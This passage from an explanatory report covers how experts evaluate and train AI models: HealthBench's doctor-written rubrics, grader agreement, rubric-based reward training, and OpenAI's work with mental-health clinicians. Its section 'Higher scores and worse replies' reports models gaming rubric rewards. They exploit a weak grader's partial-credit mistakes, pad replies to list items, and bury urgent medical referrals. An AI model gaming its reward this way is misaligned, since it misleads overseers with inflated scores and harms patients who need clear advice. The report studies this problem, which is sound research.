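| The agents' own model, alone | 58.7% | 16.7% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o, alone | 88.3% | 46.7% | 87.3% |
| PhD students, alone | 95.0% | 97.5% | 88.0% |
| Agents that could ask GPT-4o | 77.3% | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| Agents that could ask the students | 78.7% | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| Agents given a student's full solution first, then able to ask GPT-4o | 90.7% | 65.8% | 86.7% |

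The students were much better experts than GPT-4o on competition maths, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a current model would probably close most of that gap. Replacing GPT-4o with people helped less on the other two subjects.

The agents made poor use of the experts. Students alone solved 97.5 percent of the competition problems, but agents that could ask them solved only 61.7 percent. Even agents that started with a student's full solution got about a third of these problems wrong. Perhaps a small model can't identify when the student's solution is better than its own. If so, teaching an agent when to ask won't be enough on hard problems, and the system also needs a rule for when to accept the expert's answer as final.

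Because the students answered in advance, the study couldn't measure how long agents would wait for a reply or how people would cope with a stream of questions. The researchers also chose the penalty for asking. When they raised it, agents asked less often, but accuracy could fall, especially on competition maths. A firm using such a system would have to set the penalty by comparing the cost of its experts' time with the cost of a wrong answer.

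## Medical language models marked by doctors' criteria

Experts can correct a label when a question has one right answer. But a parent who asks about a baby's fever could get many different good replies, so there is no single label to match. Instead, doctors write a rubric, and a second language model, the grader, marks each reply against it. Developers can use the marks to compare models or as the reward in training.

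### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 doctors from 26 specialties, who have practised in 60 countries between them, helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automatic marking. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

A criterion has positive points if it describes something a reply should do, and negative points if it describes something a reply should avoid. The score is

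$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone writes that they have sudden chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- tells the person to call an ambulance (+7)
- explains what to do while waiting (+5)
- recommends a drug without asking about allergies (−6)

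A reply that meets the first and third criteria earns $7 - 6 = 1$ of 12 possible points, or about 8 percent. Without the drug recommendation, it would have earned 7 of 12, or 58 percent. A reply that only recommends the drug scores −50 percent.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. The grader's macro-F1 against doctors' marks was 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between doctors. Macro-F1 measures accuracy separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. In HealthBench's test of graders, doctors marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

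Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, reports OpenAI's finding that doctors scored 0.13 when they wrote replies unaided. Doctors with access to models from April 2025 scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The low unaided score doesn't show that the doctors gave bad advice. About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness and only 8 percent concern communication, so a two-sentence reply that gives the one vital instruction could lose most of the points.

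Scores also depend on the grader, so it isn't safe to compare scores from different graders. On the hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 in OpenAI's results but 0.205 when Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini to mark a sample of 250.

### How often doctors agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks by 186 of the doctors. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and usually two doctors marked it. They disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. If each doctor had ticked 77 percent of criteria at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

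OpenAI's own analysis found 55 to 75 percent agreement, both between doctors and between doctors and the grader. It presumably used a different measure, since 22.5 percent disagreement would mean 77.5 percent agreement, above that range. By either measure, agreeing with doctors as often as they agree with each other is not a very high standard for a grader.

Differences in doctors' strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent came from the particular case or from chance. Doctors had separately tagged some conversations as lacking information or being ambiguously worded. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high for these as for conversations with no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher, perhaps because doctors can agree that a reply should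 admit the uncertainty.

OpenAI could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding missing details to the conversations, such as the patient's age or medication. But most of the disagreement would remain, because missing information explained only about 3 percent of its variation.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Each medical question went through four steps:

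1. A stronger model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 replies.
3. GPT-4o mini marks every reply, either criterion by criterion or with one overall rating after reading the whole rubric.
4. GRPO, the method that compares each answer with the rest of its group, makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

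One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The printed rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose and 3 for using the patient's data, among other criteria. A reply that applied the formula to the patient's data and recommended all 780 would earn 7 of the 22 possible points, after losing one for ignoring the risk.

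The researchers compared several ways of training on HealthBench conversations and tested each model on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Doctors' criteria | 34.8% |
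| Model-written criteria based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a good model's criteria can train another model about as well as doctors' criteria can, at least as measured by HealthBench. When GPT-4o wrote criteria without seeing any reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2 percent, almost the same as with doctors' criteria. The same training setup, it seems, scored 35.9 percent in one table and 37.2 in another, so a difference of a point means little. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because in another test criteria based on reference answers did 3.9 points better than criteria written without them, but this is too strong given the GPT-4o result.

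GPT-4o mini also marked the main HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o mini's marking mistakes during training would benefit from them in the test too.

### Higher scores and worse replies

Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) later investigated this problem. The researchers trained medical models with either a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading models re-mark the replies. When GPT-4o mini was the grader, the share of newly satisfied criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

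Both graders wrongly gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit" and adds explicit checks that the required information or action is in the reply.

Using a better grader doesn't fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three leading models chose the trained model's replies for 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's replies for 78.4 percent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

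Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward the wrong things. In the model-written rubrics they used for training, 90.2 percent of the points were for including something, and 8.6 percent were for avoiding errors or other faults. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1 and 22.5 percent. It is much easier to list facts that a good reply should mention than every way it could mislead someone. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers trained each model only once.

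*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way points are added up. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on rubrics and evaluated on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that doctors broadly agreed on, such as whether a reply clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

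| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed points replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in text.

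The reward explains why. Before training, the researchers edited the model's replies to 300 medical questions and rescored them. Naming one more relevant item, without saying anything useful about it, raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping makes points depend on each other. The reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

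$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $i$. Suppose one group covers urgency, with 5 points for telling the parent to see a doctor today and 3 for listing danger signs. Another covers home care, with 2 points for fluids and 2 for checking the temperature. A reply that includes everything except "see a doctor today" earns 7 of 12 points when the criteria are added individually, but only 4 of 12 when they are grouped, because it loses all the urgency points. A failure clause can also cancel a group's points, for example if the reply delays urgent care.

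Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the replies by 42 percent recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up points causes part of the loss, but Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could also be true. Even the best rubric-trained model's replies were far less appropriate than the untrained model's.

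A model trained to imitate sample replies supplied with the rubrics did better than the rubric-trained models. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, and its coverage on the full test was slightly above that of the best rubric-trained model, but it got worse at multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. Imitation was the worst method in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, so the result probably depends heavily on which replies the model copies. For a team with good sample replies, imitation is at least worth trying before building a rubric reward.

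All these appropriateness scores come from a language model applying doctors' criteria. No doctors compared the replies.

### Revising the criteria during training

A criterion stops being useful once every reply meets it, because GRPO learns only from differences between replies in a group. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers used people and AI together to update the rubric. They added a criterion when the model's replies often showed a fault, and retired it when the fault had almost disappeared. It would be sensible to keep a test for each old fault, as the football goalkeeper's developers did, because the fault could return once its criterion is retired.

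*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates revision of the criteria by having a second version of the model write new ones at every training step. This second version earns a reward when its criteria cover different topics, lead to better revised replies, resemble HealthBench's existing criteria and spread the replies' scores apart. For example, the standard deviation of four replies' scores is zero if all four are 0.8, and 0.22 if they are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

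Choosing criteria only by how well they separate replies would be dangerous, since a criterion about bullet points could do this as well as one about drug doses. HealthBench's criteria help keep the new ones medically relevant. Ding and colleagues report meaningful gains even without HealthBench's criteria, but a developer of medical software would need doctors to check the resulting criteria.

Other projects try to reduce how much doctors have to write:

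- Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, use general criteria that apply to many conversations. Gunjal and colleagues had found that a fixed generic list missed what mattered in individual cases, so this approach depends on choosing criteria that are general but still specific enough to be useful.
- In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three different models propose criteria, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which rubric, rated these as more clinically relevant than one model's criteria. However, three models can share the same mistake, and an important criterion that only one model thinks of won't survive.

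*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of doctors' and models' criteria, though it uses them to test software that writes medical notes, not to train it. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases after first picking the best and worst of several notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note outscored the worst in all three scoring runs. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, which suggests that even experts often fail to write down the criteria they use, as Bridgewater's investors also found.

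In later versions of the software, a model's rubric and a clinician's ranked the notes about as similarly as two clinicians' rubrics did. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and the model, and 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put a pair of notes in the same order about 71 percent of the time. The model's rubrics cost about a thousandth as much as the clinicians'.

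But the notes had also improved, to a median score of about 95 percent, so there was little difference between them. In the earlier versions, which varied more in quality, clinicians agreed with each other more than with the model. That is a good reason to have doctors write at least some of the criteria, especially for a new or weak system. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the software.

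### OpenAI's work with mental-health clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped in one or more of four ways: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of different models' replies, and advising on the overall approach. OpenAI describes the training only as "post-training", so it is unclear whether the clinicians' replies served as demonstrations, helped define a reward, or both.

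Clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests of the updated and earlier versions of GPT-5:

| Subject | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Replies rated | Automated test, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% to 92% acceptable |
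| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 77% to 91% acceptable |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 507 | 50% to 97% acceptable |

OpenAI estimates from real use that unwanted replies fell by 65 to 80 percent between the August 15 version of GPT-5 and the updated version, which *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to October 3. The clinicians compared the update with a different model, so their ratings can't confirm this estimate. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Nobody can tell how much the clinicians contributed unless the update is compared with a version trained without their help.

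The reduction in the headline applies to the replies that were already failing, so if 10 of 100 replies failed before, 2 to 3.5 would fail afterwards. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, misreads the headline to mean that more than 20 percent of all replies still fall short. The article is right, however, that the 95 percent reliability OpenAI claims for long conversations measures how well the model follows OpenAI's own specification.

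The score of 92 percent on the automated test measures how well replies fit OpenAI's written guidelines, which clinicians reviewed. It can't mean that 92 percent of replies would satisfy any given clinician, because pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time.

In a later update, OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up over a conversation, and in another it says it has developed tests that simulate long mental-health conversations. These tests could catch problems that ratings of individual replies miss, but they are the company's own. As with the sepsis agents, the evidence would be much stronger if someone had measured whether people were better off afterwards.

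### Which doctors and countries count

HealthBench's 262 doctors have practised in 60 countries, but those countries may not be evenly represented. An equal spread would give four or five doctors per country, and a few countries could account for most of them. A doctor who once practised in a country also may not know what care is available there now. Advice to go straight to a hospital may be right in Los Angeles but useless to someone a day's travel from the nearest hospital. About 22 percent of HealthBench's conversations test whether a model adapts to such differences, but the quality of that test depends on how well the doctors who wrote the criteria know local conditions.

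Seniority may matter too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, compared the marks of 90 doctors, 80 of them residents, with those of 45 mostly more senior doctors. Agreement was substantial but uneven. Many of the hardest cases were plausible replies that didn't say when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid.

Developers should publish how many reviewers they have from each country, specialty and level of experience, and check whether the results differ between groups. They should also ask patients. OpenAI's list of mental-health contributors names three kinds of clinician but no people who have been through a crisis. Such people may know better than a clinician which replies would make them close the app.

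### What to do when experts disagree

HealthBench's agreed criteria avoid many disputes by covering only behaviour that doctors broadly support. This makes the marks more reliable but leaves out difficult questions on which guidance might be most useful. A majority vote keeps those questions but can hide a serious warning. If three clinicians approve of a reply to a suicidal person and a fourth thinks it is dangerous, the majority label will reward that reply every time it appears in training.

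A better approach is to find out why the clinicians disagree. If the conversation lacks information, someone can add it, or the criteria can reward the model for asking for it. If the clinicians follow different national guidelines, the right reply may depend on the user's country. If they still disagree about safety after discussing it, the developers can leave that criterion out of the reward, so that training doesn't favor either view, and save the case for human review.

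### Can a company's own reviewers be independent?

The clinicians who graded OpenAI's mental-health tests come from its Global Physician Network, a group of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists that the company built. OpenAI calls these clinicians "independent", but it set the project's priorities and published the results. Its announcement doesn't say whether any of the clinicians who rated replies also wrote the ideal ones.

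Their ratings still have some value. Companies need specialists' help and should pay for it, and a clinician can give an honest opinion about a client's product. OpenAI also published the rates of disagreement and the clinicians' percentages, which were less impressive than its own. But it is misleading to call this expert consultation independent review. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that the clinicians could have stopped the update, whereas the ethics board that approved the toothbrushing trial could have refused permission.

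In an independent review, someone other than the company should choose the reviewers and the conversations. The reviewers should have access to the evidence and be free to publish what they find, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. HealthBench provides much better access to the evidence, because OpenAI released the conversations and criteria. An outside researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* praised this openness, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to study the doctors' disagreements. OpenAI also built mental-health tests with the same network, but it uses those internally.

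Courts may provide another kind of scrutiny. OpenAI says a court has combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. Unlike invited reviewers, a court can order a company to hand over documents.

### Professionals who train possible replacements

Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes a growing market for experts' judgement. Mercor, which recruits these experts, pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. One job posting was for a physician with experience of Rwandan primary care.

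The article's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The article describes a speech and language pathologist whose corrections became unnecessary within about a week, but she was training models in Portuguese and creative writing, so her experience doesn't show that a model could treat her patients. The concern is still reasonable, because a doctor usually writes a criterion once, while a company can use it to mark millions of replies from a system that may later compete with doctors.

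Working conditions also affect the quality of the training. Human Resources Director reports that a biology professor faced growing hours and tighter deadlines, and that the time limit for one rater of Google's AI products fell from 30 minutes to 15. A doctor in a hurry will probably write the obvious criteria, such as "mentions fluids", and skip the penalties for harmful replies, which are harder to think of. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such penalties were missing. Companies should tell doctors what their criteria will train, give them enough time, and negotiate payment for continued use. Doctors who object to the purpose can then refuse before the model is trained on their judgement, which is hard to withdraw afterwards.
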